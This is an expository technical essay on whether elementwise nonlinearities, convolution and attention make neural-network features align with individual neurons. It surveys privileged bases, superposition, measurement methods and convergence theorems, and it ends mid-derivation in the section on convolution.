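# Convolution, multi-head attention and the alignment of learned features with coordinate axes

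## What it means for a feature to lie on a coordinate axis, and how this is measured

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. After training, these lists carry information about the input, such as whether a photograph contains an animal or whether a sentence is in French. A learned feature is aligned with a coordinate axis when one number in the list carries this information alone, so that a single neuron tracks a single property. The information can also be spread across many numbers, and then the value of any one neuron reveals little about it.

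People often say that two kinds of layer concentrate information in single neurons. Convolutional layers, which are widely used in image recognition, apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Attention layers, which distinguish the transformers behind current language models, let each position in a text draw on other positions through several parallel units called attention heads. Whether this is true matters most to interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internals what it computes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. If the coordinate axes, which correspond to single neurons, are arbitrary, studying single neurons reveals nothing more than studying random directions would, but if the axes are special, methods that ignore them discard information.

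### Vectors, features and rotations

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input, or for one position of an input. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. The stored numbers are the point's coordinates in the standard basis, which has one axis per neuron, or one per channel in a convolutional layer, where a channel holds the output of one filter at every position.

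A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though nobody has a definition that settles every case. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, while conceding that it is slightly circular. Much of the later work builds on their account of how a network stores features, in which each feature has a direction and the activation vector is the sum f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input and Wᵢ is its direction. The strengths may depend on the input in very complicated ways, but the activation vector is linear in the strengths.

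A feature is axis-aligned if its direction lies on or near an axis of the standard basis. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent fur in the direction (1, 0) and grass in the direction (0, 1). A photograph of a dog on a lawn, with fur at strength 0.8 and grass at 0.3, gives the activation vector (0.8, 0.3), so each neuron's activation is the strength of one feature. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) uses fur and grass to illustrate this textbook idea of one neuron per concept.

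Rotating everything by 45 degrees gives fur the direction (0.71, 0.71) and grass the direction (−0.71, 0.71), and the same photograph now gives the activations (0.35, 0.78). Neither number is the amount of fur or the amount of grass, but the layer has lost no information, because the next layer can weight both neurons by 0.71 and recover the fur strength, 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.80. The same holds for any rotation, which here means any orthogonal change of basis, one that keeps all lengths and angles, so reflections count too. If a matrix Q rotates the activation vector x, the next layer's weight matrix W can be replaced by WQᵀ. Then WQᵀQx = Wx, since QᵀQ is the identity, so the two networks give the same output for every input and no test of the outputs can distinguish them.

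The compensation works because no operation acts on the individual coordinates between the rotation and its reversal. An operation is equivariant if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way; doubling a vector is an example. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is elementwise, meaning that it acts on each coordinate separately, and it is not equivariant. In the rotated layer, pure grass is (−0.71, 0.71). ReLU changes this to (0, 0.71), and reversing the rotation then gives half fur and half grass.

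### Privileged bases, and why they guarantee nothing

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls a basis privileged when some aspect of a model's architecture, such as ReLU, encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. It lists tokens (the word pieces of the input), attention patterns and the activations of the feedforward layers as having a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, does not have one, because rotating it along with every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The queries, keys and values inside an attention head also lack one.

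This definition combines a cause with its expected effect. It is clearer to call a basis privileged when the architecture or the training procedure treats its directions differently from others, whether or not features align with them. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a privileged basis "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned" and is only the minimal condition for the question of alignment to make sense. They call a representation "basis-aligned" only when every feature direction has a single non-zero entry, and "partially basis-aligned" when the directions have few non-zero entries.

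Other work defines a privileged basis differently. Bird built activation functions that act along directions he chose, so the privileged basis differs from the standard one and may contain more directions than there are neurons. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the axes must align with the structure of the training objective; an ordering of axes that comes from regularisation or the optimiser alone is not enough. The wider definition is more useful for studying a network component by component, since the optimiser is one of the components that might cause the alignment.

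The usual explanation for why features lie off the axes that an architecture favours is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance with two numbers. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference between overlapping directions adds little error. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which leaves room for many features.

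If a layer has more features than neurons, at least one neuron has to represent several features. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones, and describe polysemantic neurons as a consequence of superposition. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Both neurons in the turned fur-and-grass layer are polysemantic, even though the layer has two dimensions for its two features and so involves no superposition.

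### Two forms of the claim, and four kinds of axis

The claim that convolution or attention favours particular axes has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that the operation treats some axes as special. This can be settled mathematically, by checking whether a rotation before the operation can be undone after it. The strong form is that features in trained networks align with the neuron axes. A derivation about a single layer type cannot establish this, because what a network learns also depends on the data and the optimiser. Arguments for the strong form often start by proving the weak one, and they tend to fail at the step between the two, because the axes that the operation singles out may not be neuron axes.

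A convolutional layer's output for one image is a block of numbers with a row, a column and a channel. A transformer layer's output has a position in the text and a coordinate, and inside an attention layer each number also belongs to a head. So "axis" can mean at least four things:

- a pixel of the input, or a spatial frequency (the strength of one wave pattern, coarse or fine, across the whole image);
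- a position in the image or a token in the text;
- a channel or neuron, which is what the strong form is about;
- the index of an attention head.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) use algebra that separates positions from neurons. They write a head's operation as A ⊗ W_O W_V, where the attention pattern A mixes information across positions, and the product of the output and value matrices, W_O W_V, acts on the vector at each position in the same way. A convolution has a similar form. It is a sum of terms Aᵛ ⊗ Wᵥ over the filter's offsets v, where Aᵛ always picks out the position at that offset. In attention, heads take the place of offsets. If a head always attends to the previous word, that is a fact about A, and so about positions, and it doesn't determine whether "this text is French" lies on one coordinate of the vector or on five hundred.

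### Random rotation as a control

Nearly every measure of alignment needs a baseline, and rotation supplies one. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) drew a rotation Q uniformly at random, applied it to a layer's activations and recomputed its score. The rotated layer carries the same information, since the next layer could undo Q, so any drop in the score is due to the change of axes. In their image classifier, the score fell by 80%. Fractional powers Q^α, with α from 0 to 1, rotate the axes gradually, and a steady decline in the score as α increases is harder to attribute to one unlucky rotation.

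Beating a random basis shows only that the stored axes are better than typical ones for the score in question. They could still be far from good. De Varda and colleagues therefore add a ceiling by searching for the rotation that maximises the score and evaluating it on held-out data. In the 12 language models they tested, the stored axes scored above random bases but well below the ceiling, which is why the paper's title includes the phrase "partially canonical".

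The control has a second weakness in layers that end in an activation function. The function itself shapes the distribution of activation vectors (ReLU, for example, leaves no negative values), and a rotation destroys that shape along with any alignment of features. For this reason, Bird removed the activation function just before the layer he measured.

### Kurtosis and the size of activations

Kurtosis measures how far a set of numbers departs from evenness towards a few extreme values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, apply it across the coordinates of one activation vector and average over many tokens. For a vector with n coordinates, the uncentred version (which does not subtract the mean first) is

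K = n · Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)².

Their model has 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. If only one of them is non-zero, with value a, the numerator is 1,280·a⁴ and the denominator is a⁴, so K = 1,280 whatever the size of a. (Subtracting the mean first would change this to about 1,278.) A random rotation spreads the same vector over all the coordinates, each with a typical magnitude of about 0.028a, and the expected kurtosis becomes 3n/(n + 2), which is 2.995 here. A vector with ten equal non-zero entries has a kurtosis of 128. The minimum is 1, when all entries have the same magnitude.

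The value 3 applies beyond this example. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions look like independent draws from a Gaussian (the bell curve), whose kurtosis is 3, and a sum of such directions also looks Gaussian. So if features lie in random directions, every activation vector should score about 3. The researchers checked this by rotating their model's activations, which had scored far above 3 in the stored axes, and got almost exactly 3.

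The measure can mislead in both directions. Elhage and colleagues note that a value of 3 does not prove that the basis is unprivileged. If each neuron carried its own feature and the feature strengths followed a Gaussian distribution, the score would be 3 despite perfect alignment. A higher value can also arise when no feature lies on any axis. For example, passing Gaussian noise through a ReLU gives an uncentred kurtosis of 6, only because half of the entries become zero.

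High kurtosis can show that a few coordinates have unusually large values, but showing that those coordinates are meaningful takes separate evidence. The study began from "outliers", coordinates with values up to 20 times those of any other, which Tim Dettmers had reported in large transformers. An outlier was defined by an absolute value above 6, so the criterion concerned only size. A vector with 1,279 coordinates of plus or minus 1 and one coordinate of 20 has a kurtosis of about 73, but if that last coordinate is 20 for every input, it carries no information about the input. A neuron that tracks fur perfectly but takes only modest values may leave the vector's kurtosis near 3.

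### The spotlight method

Bird's Spotlight Resonance Method is based on angles, whereas kurtosis is based on magnitudes. The method takes two directions of the candidate basis, centers a cone on one of them, and rotates the cone through a full circle in the plane they span. It records the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle, then repeats the process for the other pairs. If activations cluster on the axes, the share peaks every 90 degrees, at the axes. Peaks midway between the axes indicate what Bird calls anti-alignment, and a flat curve indicates no preference. A signed variant subtracts the share in the opposite cone, which separates a neuron's positive responses from its negative ones.

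The user has to choose the cone's width and know the candidate basis in advance. Bird mostly required a cosine of at least 0.9 between the vector and the spotlight, which gives a cone extending about 26 degrees to each side. Some networks gave a signal only with wider cones, in one case at a cosine of 0.6. Geometry alone can also produce a misleading pattern. All sweeps that share an axis must give the same value when the spotlight points along it, so their curves cross there even in an untrained network.

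A more important limitation here is that the method locates activation vectors, which need not point in the same directions as features. If fur and grass again lie exactly on the axes, and the network is shown pictures that contain both in equal measure, the activation vectors lie at 45 degrees to the axes. The curve then suggests anti-alignment, although both features are perfectly aligned. Bird says that clustering over a whole dataset would suggest a concept-per-neuron code but not establish it, and that one must also split the data into meaningful categories and check whether single neurons separate them. The Privileged-Plane Projective method, a related tool in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), keeps the lengths of the vectors as well as their angles, whereas the spotlight method discards length.

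### Matching neurons to named concepts

Testing whether a neuron has a recognisable meaning requires an outside reference, and the most direct one is a set of human labels. Bau and colleagues assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarged its activation map to the size of the image, and marked the region above that level. They then compared this region with the labelled region for each concept, dividing the area of their overlap by their combined area. If the ratio was above 0.04, they counted the neuron as a detector for that concept. They scored each layer by the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

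That threshold is lenient, though the researchers found that changing it altered the counts but not the ranking of networks. A neuron can pass the threshold for several concepts, but only the best match is counted, so a polysemantic neuron can score as well as a monosemantic one. The larger limitation is that a neuron scores nothing if it tracks something absent from the labels. Human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where the labels had few words for the colours and textures that the neurons detected. They accepted 91% and 82% of labels written by people for the same layers. Low counts in early layers are therefore weak evidence that no features there lie on an axis.

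For language models, Gurnee and colleagues use sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 detects French text as well as one with k = 100, a single neuron is enough. False positives and false negatives give further information about the neuron. For example, one that fires on all French text but also on much else is either polysemantic or represents something broader than French. The result also depends on the counterexamples used. A probe for politicians that has seen only politicians and random words may have found a neuron for people. De Varda and colleagues use a softer version, in which the probe may use all neurons and the kurtosis of its weights shows whether the weight is concentrated on a few of them. Unlike in the previous use of kurtosis, a high value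 here bears on meaning, because the weights refer to a labelled property.

### Matching coordinates by correlation

When the true factors behind the data are known, as in synthetic experiments, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single coordinates recover them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the measure to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) computes it by taking the absolute correlation of every coordinate with every factor, finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averaging over the pairs. If one neuron holds fur and another holds grass, the MCC is 1, whatever their order. If the layer is then rotated by 45 degrees, and fur and grass are independent and equally variable, each neuron has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each feature, so the MCC drops to 0.71.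 A linear regression would still recover both features perfectly, so the coefficient of determination R², which is often reported beside the MCC, cannot detect the rotation. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) distinguishes a strong MCC, which compares individual coordinates with the factors, from a weak MCC, which first applies the best linear map and so undoes any rotation.

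*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the strong kind on artificial representations of controlled quality, and it did badly. When the underlying factors are correlated, the MCC rises towards 1 even for a representation that mixes them all. Because it scores only matched pairs, it stays at 1.0 when a representation drops nine factors out of ten. If several coordinates jointly encode one factor, as a sine and a cosine encode an angle, the MCC falls even though the factor is fully recoverable. Small samples are perhaps the worst problem in practice. With two samples per coordinate, pure noise scored 0.83, and the researchers consider the measure unreliable below about ten samples per coordinate. A study that runs a few hundred sentences through a model with 4,096 coordinates falls far short of that. de Varda and colleagues, who use 627 sentences in part of their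 study, avoid the inflation by choosing the pairs on one part of the data and computing the correlations on another, so chance matches don't raise the score.

### Matching neurons between networks

Correlation can also match neurons between two separately trained networks, without labels or true factors. The standard measures of similarity between networks can't show whether individual neurons correspond, because their values don't change when the activations are rotated. Procrustes distance, for example, aligns the activations X and Y of two networks on the same inputs by minimising ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) starts from the same formula but restricts Q to permutations. A permutation can reorder neurons but can't mix them, so the distance is small only if the individual neurons correspond.

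Matching neurons by permutation requires networks of equal size. Khosla and Williams remove this restriction by letting each neuron split its weight among several neurons in the other network, with equal total weight for every neuron within a network. The matching that minimizes the weighted squared distance between neurons' responses defines the soft matching distance, and it also yields an average correlation between matched neurons. Some earlier work instead paired each neuron with its best partner in the other network, which makes wide layers look too similar to other networks. In Khosla and Williams's example, a six-neuron network contains the neurons of two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common. Best-partner matching gives each smaller network a score of 1 against the larger one, while soft matching gives 0.5. The axis-by-axis score of de Varda and colleagues also uses best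 partners, but rotation doesn't change a layer's width, so the problem affects their comparison of stored with rotated axes much less than their raw scores.

Soft matching combined with gradual rotation can distinguish two hypotheses. Under the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis, networks trained from different starting points learn the same geometry in unrelated orientations, so rotating one of them should not affect how well they match. Under the "convergent basis" hypothesis, the match should be best in the original axes and worsen as they are rotated. If the match worsens, this shows that neurons recur across networks, but not what they represent. Khosla and Williams remark that most hidden units, as far as anyone can tell, have no meaning that a person could name.

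## Elementwise nonlinearities: how they single out the neuron axes

A network made only of linear layers has no preferred axes. If two consecutive layers have weights W₁ and W₂, replacing them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ gives the same output for any invertible matrix A, whether it rotates, stretches or shears the intermediate vector. An elementwise nonlinear function between the two layers rules out almost all choices of A.

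### Which changes of basis pass through an activation function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis remain possible with an activation function σ. They looked for the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. If such a B exists, the next layer can use W₂B⁻¹ in place of W₂, and the change of basis leaves the network's output unchanged.

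For ReLU, three choices of input settle the question. Let aⱼ be column j of A, and eⱼ the unit vector along axis j.

1. With x = eⱼ, the condition becomes ReLU(aⱼ) = Beⱼ. So column j of B is column j of A with its negative entries set to zero.
2. With x = −eⱼ, the right-hand side is zero, so ReLU(−aⱼ) = 0. This means that A has no negative entries, and therefore B = A.
3. With x = eⱼ − t·eₖ for a positive t, ReLU(x) is eⱼ, and the condition in row i is max(0, aᵢⱼ − t·aᵢₖ) = aᵢⱼ. If aᵢⱼ is positive, aᵢₖ has to be zero, so no row has more than one non-zero entry.

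An invertible matrix needs a non-zero entry in every row and column, so A can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number. Every such matrix satisfies ReLU(Ax) = A ReLU(x), since ReLU(dz) = d·ReLU(z) for positive d. The only rotations among these matrices reorder the neurons without rescaling them.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, restricts scaling more because it levels off at 1 and −1. With x = t·eⱼ, the condition is tanh(t·aᵢⱼ) = bᵢⱼ·tanh(t). As t grows, this forces bᵢⱼ to equal the sign of aᵢⱼ, and the equation then holds for all t only if aᵢⱼ is 1, −1 or 0. If a row has k non-zero entries, setting each corresponding coordinate of x to t or −t, with the same sign as the entry, gives tanh(kt) on the left and k·tanh(t) on the right. As t grows, the left side approaches 1 and the right side approaches k, so k is 1. Tanh therefore allows permutations with sign flips.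 *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* names the same group.

Other elementwise functions differ only in the scalings they allow. The sigmoid allows none, so A must be a permutation. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates a theorem of Godfrey and colleagues that if a nonlinear σ meets mild conditions on its smoothness and its values at 0 and 1, A must be a permutation times a diagonal matrix. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, meets these conditions.

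An example with two neurons shows why the next layer cannot compensate for a rotation. Suppose first that A swaps the neurons and multiplies them by 2 and 3. Then (1, −2) becomes (−4, 3), and ReLU gives (0, 3). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which A also turns into (0, 3). If A instead rotates by 30 degrees, (1, −2) becomes (1.87, −1.23) and (1, −1) becomes (1.37, −0.37), which ReLU turns into (1.87, 0) and (1.37, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU sends both inputs to (1, 0) and discards the difference between them, so B would have to turn this one vector into both (1.87, 0) and (1.37, 0), which is impossible.

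This proves the weak form of the claim for elementwise functions, but not the strong one.

### Two tests on trained image classifiers

Godfrey and colleagues checked the algebra on a five-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the values entering one layer's ReLU by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Accuracy was about 87% before the change, and it recovered much better when the matrix was a permutation with positive scalings than when it was a random rotation.

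Their second test bears on the strong form. Bau and colleagues had found that rotating a layer's activations reduces the number of units that match a human concept. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the measurement on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and on two networks with no activation function at the output of their residual blocks. Rotation reduced the share of units that match a concept in the ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the other two.

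This fall is expected if features follow the axes that ReLU singles out. But ReLU makes activations non-negative, which could also cause the fall, so a cleaner test uses the inputs to the nonlinearity being studied.

### Moving the axes

Bird measured such activations and also moved the axes. His activation functions start from a set of chosen directions bᵢ:

σ(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ.

The function takes the component of x along each direction, applies tanh to it, and sums the results along the same directions. This is ordinary tanh when the directions are the standard axes, but with rotated axes the function acts on mixtures of neurons and no single neuron is special. To allow any number of directions, Bird restricted each one to positive components, so an ordinary axis counts as two directions. His representative case has 24 neurons and 48 directions, which amounts to tanh along 24 rotated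 axes.

The networks were autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They worked on CIFAR and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Bird tried to remove every other influence that might favour an axis:

- He used gradient descent with momentum, because Adam and most other adaptive optimisers rescale each stored coordinate separately.
- He drew the initial weights from a Gaussian distribution that looks the same in every direction.
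- He used no regularisation and no normalisation.
- He chose reconstruction over classification, since a classifier's output layer reserves one coordinate for each class.

One influence remained. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the data fill a box whose sides are parallel to the pixel axes.

In the representative case, the activations clustered around the 48 chosen directions after training but not before. For a network with 10 neurons and 20 directions, Bird ran the same sweep in three bases. The chosen basis gave a strong signal and a random basis gave none. The standard basis gave one small peak, which he attributes to a chance closeness between the standard and chosen bases or to a few stray activations. Because no activation function came before the measured layer in these small models, the clustering must have come from training, during which the encoder's weights adapted to the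 activation function that follows that layer.

This is good evidence that the function caused the clusters, because they moved when its axes moved, but it is weaker evidence about features. In some planes of the representative case, the peak held about 90% of activations, while many other planes stayed near zero. Cones of 26 degrees around perpendicular axes do not overlap, so most images must have shared one direction in the planes with the 90% peak, and that direction can hardly distinguish them. Bird suggests that bias terms or an excess of neurons may be responsible.

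He looked for meaning in single neurons (in the chosen basis) by comparing their responses across image classes. One neuron in a CIFAR network responded negatively to ships and aeroplanes and positively to frogs, horses and deer. He interprets it as a detector that distinguishes water and sky from woodland. Two others seemed to separate vehicles from pets and to respond to round, eye-like shapes. He calls these readings subjective. Several neurons duplicated the first, and some showed no difference between classes.

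The activations did not always gather on the chosen directions, either. With 25 evenly spread directions for 24 neurons, the activations fell midway between the directions in the small networks and on the directions in the large ones. A network with 24 neurons and 96 directions also showed the midway pattern, but only with a very wide cone. Tanh's symmetry allows alignment with either the axes or the diagonals (±1, …, ±1), because permutations and sign flips map each set onto itself. ReLU's symmetry distinguishes the two, because it includes stretching one coordinate, which moves a diagonal but not an axis. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the axes are the only finite set of directions preserved by all of ReLU's symmetries. Bird suggests that capacity may play a role, since a layer of n neurons has 2n directions along its axes but 2ⁿ diagonals, although using the diagonals causes more interference.

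All of these networks were small and fully connected, and the measured layers in the reported examples had 10 or 24 neurons. The design also excluded the optimiser, regularisation and class labels, so their influence cannot be compared with that of the activation function.

### Removing the axes

If elementwise functions cause the clustering, a function without axes should not produce it. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* tests this with isotropic tanh,

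f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖,

which shortens a vector but keeps its direction. A rotation Q does not change lengths, so f(Qx) = Q f(x), and every rotation passes through. On the axes the two functions agree: both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). Elsewhere they differ. Ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76), and the isotropic version gives (0.63, 0.63).

Bird trained five CIFAR autoencoders with ordinary tanh and five with isotropic tanh, using 18 neurons in the measured layer. With ordinary tanh, the activations condensed during training into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or midway between them, while with isotropic tanh they stayed spread out. The number of activations close enough to the measured planes to appear in the plots rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh and stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. The count of 200,000 exceeds the number of training images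 because a vector near one axis is counted in all 17 planes that contain that axis. About 12,000 such vectors could account for it, which is still a large increase.

Comparing leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values rather than deleting them, with an isotropic counterpart gave a similar contrast. Unlike tanh, leaky ReLU never levels off, so saturation cannot explain the contrast. In deeper autoencoders, some isotropic networks did form clusters away from the standard axes, which Bird takes to reflect the data. A few isotropic plots also showed faint spots on the axes. Bird attributes these spots to the way the method combines overlapping planes, since they also appeared when he measured the same networks in rotated bases.

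Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, turns the missing axes to practical use. Any weight matrix W factors into RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ is diagonal. In an ordinary network the rotations get stuck at the activation functions. In an isotropic network they pass through, and the neighbouring layers can absorb them:

W₃f(W₂f(W₁x)) = (W₃R) f(Λ f(QᵀW₁x)).

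Bias vectors rotate in the same way. The middle layer now connects each neuron to exactly one other, with a strength given by the diagonal of Λ, and the network computes the same function as before. The original neurons were therefore not a special choice of axes, since any rotation of them could have computed the same function.

He tested this on a classifier for Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, with hidden layers of 100 neurons. Rewriting a layer in diagonal form, or adding up to 75 neurons to it, changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, about what rounding error would cause. Removing the 50 weakest neurons without retraining changed the outputs by 3 to 4%, and removing 75 changed them by about 63%.

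Giving up the neuron axes reportedly does little harm to performance, but few experiments have tested this. In the 2025 autoencoders, isotropic functions gave a lower reconstruction error, though Bird calls the result preliminary. In the 2026 work, networks that added and removed neurons during training matched a fixed-width control to within 0.2 percentage points on three simple image sets, but this experiment tested changes in width and did not compare isotropic with elementwise functions. Bird says that he was testing the mechanism rather than competing with the best networks, and that there is still no general proof that networks with isotropic functions can approximate any function. It is unknown whether a large language model could perform about as well without elementwise functions.

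### Whether hard tasks force networks onto the same axes

Bird's explanation of alignment does not depend on the task, but Yamins and Nayebi (2026) emphasise the task in *Contravariance Theory*. They start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so networks that solve it independently should be more alike. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) converts one network's values before the activation function into the other's. The networks are strongly aligned if the map only reorders and rescales individual neurons. Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, for every axis that the task uses.

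The proof for ReLU uses creases, the places where the next layer's values change slope abruptly as the input varies. Suppose network A has two neurons with values z₁ and z₂ before ReLU. Its creases are where z₁ = 0 and where z₂ = 0. Network B has the same two values rotated by 45 degrees, so the networks are weakly aligned at this layer, but B's creases are where z₁ = z₂ and where z₁ = −z₂. An affine map cannot move a crease, so the networks cannot also be weakly aligned at the next layer. If two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their creases must coincide, so each neuron in one is a multiple of a neuron in the other.

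A neuron counts as used only if the inputs fall on both sides of its crease and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. Let d be the width of the layer and m the fewest used neurons with which any network of that architecture can solve the task. The theorem guarantees at least a fraction m/d of the neurons match. If a task needs 60 neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% must match.

The second theorem drops the requirement that two adjacent layers agree. If two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer, and every layer is minimal (roughly, no neuron's function duplicates another's or can be built from the others'), then the networks are strongly aligned at every earlier layer. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that hard tasks cause privileged axes.

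That conclusion holds only where the activation function has already singled out some axes. In an isotropic network, no crease belongs to a particular neuron, and rotating a hidden layer gives another exact solution, however hard the task. So the theorems are better read as adding to Bird's argument than as an alternative to it. Once the activation function has determined which axes can matter, the task determines how many of them two networks must share.

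#### How far the assumptions hold in large networks

Nobody has measured m/d for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi argue that it is probably not tiny, because extra parameters do not by themselves imply unused neurons, and because language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that they use the added capacity. They concede that a real estimate would need pruning experiments or retraining at restricted widths.

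Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, are more sceptical. They study networks with one hidden layer that have more neurons than their function requires. Without changing its output, such a network can gain neurons whose effects cancel, split one neuron into several copies, or rescale a neuron and compensate in the next layer. These changes can make the similarities between the hidden layer's responses to different inputs look almost arbitrary. If networks grow along with the difficulty of their tasks, the range of solutions need not shrink, so Theiss and colleagues conclude that the principle can fail without further constraints. Choosing the solution with the smallest weights restores a unique geometry under certain conditions, which makes weight decay relevant.

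The objection weakens claims about axes less than claims about geometry. Adding, copying and rescaling neurons never rotates them into one another. Theiss and colleagues themselves prove that, within each family of equivalent networks, every crease the function needs stays on at least one neuron. The guarantee is weaker in a wide network. If the function needs 100 neurons out of 1,000, the theorem guarantees a match for 10% of them and doesn't cover the rest.

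The second theorem's guarantee can also weaken with depth when agreement is only approximate. The version that tolerates errors multiplies the squared mismatch at the final layer by a constant L² for each layer back from there. If L were 2, going back ten layers would multiply it by about a million. For a layer of 1,000 neurons and a required match of 0.9, the bound would then give a guarantee only if the final mismatch were below about 0.003. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real architectures, and they leave open whether training leads networks towards the exceptional cases.

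In experiments on convolutional networks, the axes of independently trained networks partly agree. Khosla and Williams found that they match better than chance. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) found that even wide networks do not converge to a single basis, although their axes became considerably more similar when the networks shared a few frozen early layers. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. A connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons reduced accuracy by less than about 10% at most layers, but an unrestricted linear layer did clearly better.

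Yamins and Nayebi also cite networks in which weak alignment between training runs is high before each ReLU and much lower after it. If the neurons had corresponded one to one before the ReLU, alignment would have stayed high after it, because ReLU commutes with reordering and positive rescaling. The drop therefore suggests that the neurons in these networks are not close to a one-to-one correspondence across runs.

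In transformers, the theorems apply to the hidden neurons of the feedforward layers but not to the residual stream, where no elementwise function acts. They therefore don't explain the weak preference for stored axes that de Varda and colleagues found in language models. The Adam optimizer is one possible explanation.

### Why superposition can defeat the incentive to align

Even where networks share the same axes, their features need not lie on them, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also notes. Elhage and colleagues describe a privileged basis as an incentive for features to align with the axes. When each neuron represents one feature, the next layer can read that feature with a single weight and without interference. But n neurons can then represent only n features, or 2n if positive and negative values represent different features. If there are more features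 than that, a perfectly aligned network has to leave some out.

A small calculation shows when this causes too much error. Two ReLU neurons must encode three features, fur, grass and water, each of which is present independently with probability p and has strength 1 when present. An aligned code gives fur and grass a neuron each and omits water. The best constant guess for water is p, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p).

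A superposed code keeps fur at (1, 0) and grass at (0, 1), and puts water on the diagonal, at (1, 1). With h₁ and h₂ as the neurons' activations, the next layer can compute

- fur as ReLU(h₁ − h₂),
- grass as ReLU(h₂ − h₁),
- water as ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

All three answers are exactly right when at most one feature is present. Errors arise when features coincide. For example, fur and grass together give (1, 1), which the next layer treats as water. The expected total squared error over all combinations is 5p² + p³.

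When each feature appears in 5% of images, the superposed code has an error of 0.013 and the aligned code 0.048. At 30%, the superposed code has the larger error, 0.477 against 0.210. The two errors are equal at about 16%. Rare features thus favour superposition even though ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the axes are fully privileged. ReLU even helps superposition, because a linear readout could not recover three independent features from two numbers, while the ReLUs in the next layer remove the interference whenever only one feature is present.

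Superposition can leave some features aligned with the neuron axes. In this code, fur and grass still lie on the axes and only water lies off them, but both neurons are polysemantic. Two networks that learned this code would match neuron for neuron, as the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi require, and the first neuron in each would respond to both fur and water.

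## Convolution: which axes the operation itself singles out

Nearly every convolutional network applies ReLU or a similar function after its convolutions, so its channels have the preferred axes that any elementwise function creates. To test whether convolution adds preferred axes of its own, one can remove the activation function and check, as before, whether the neighbouring layers can absorb a rotation.

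### Rotating the channels

Take a signal with a single row of positions, and write xᵣ[p] for the value of channel r at position p. A convolution computes output channel c as

y_c[p] = Σᵥ Σᵣ Wᵥ[c, r] · xᵣ[p + v],

where v runs over the filter's offsets and r over the input channels. An image needs two position indices, but nothing else changes. The sum over r is a matrix product, so if x[p] is the vector of all channels at position p, then

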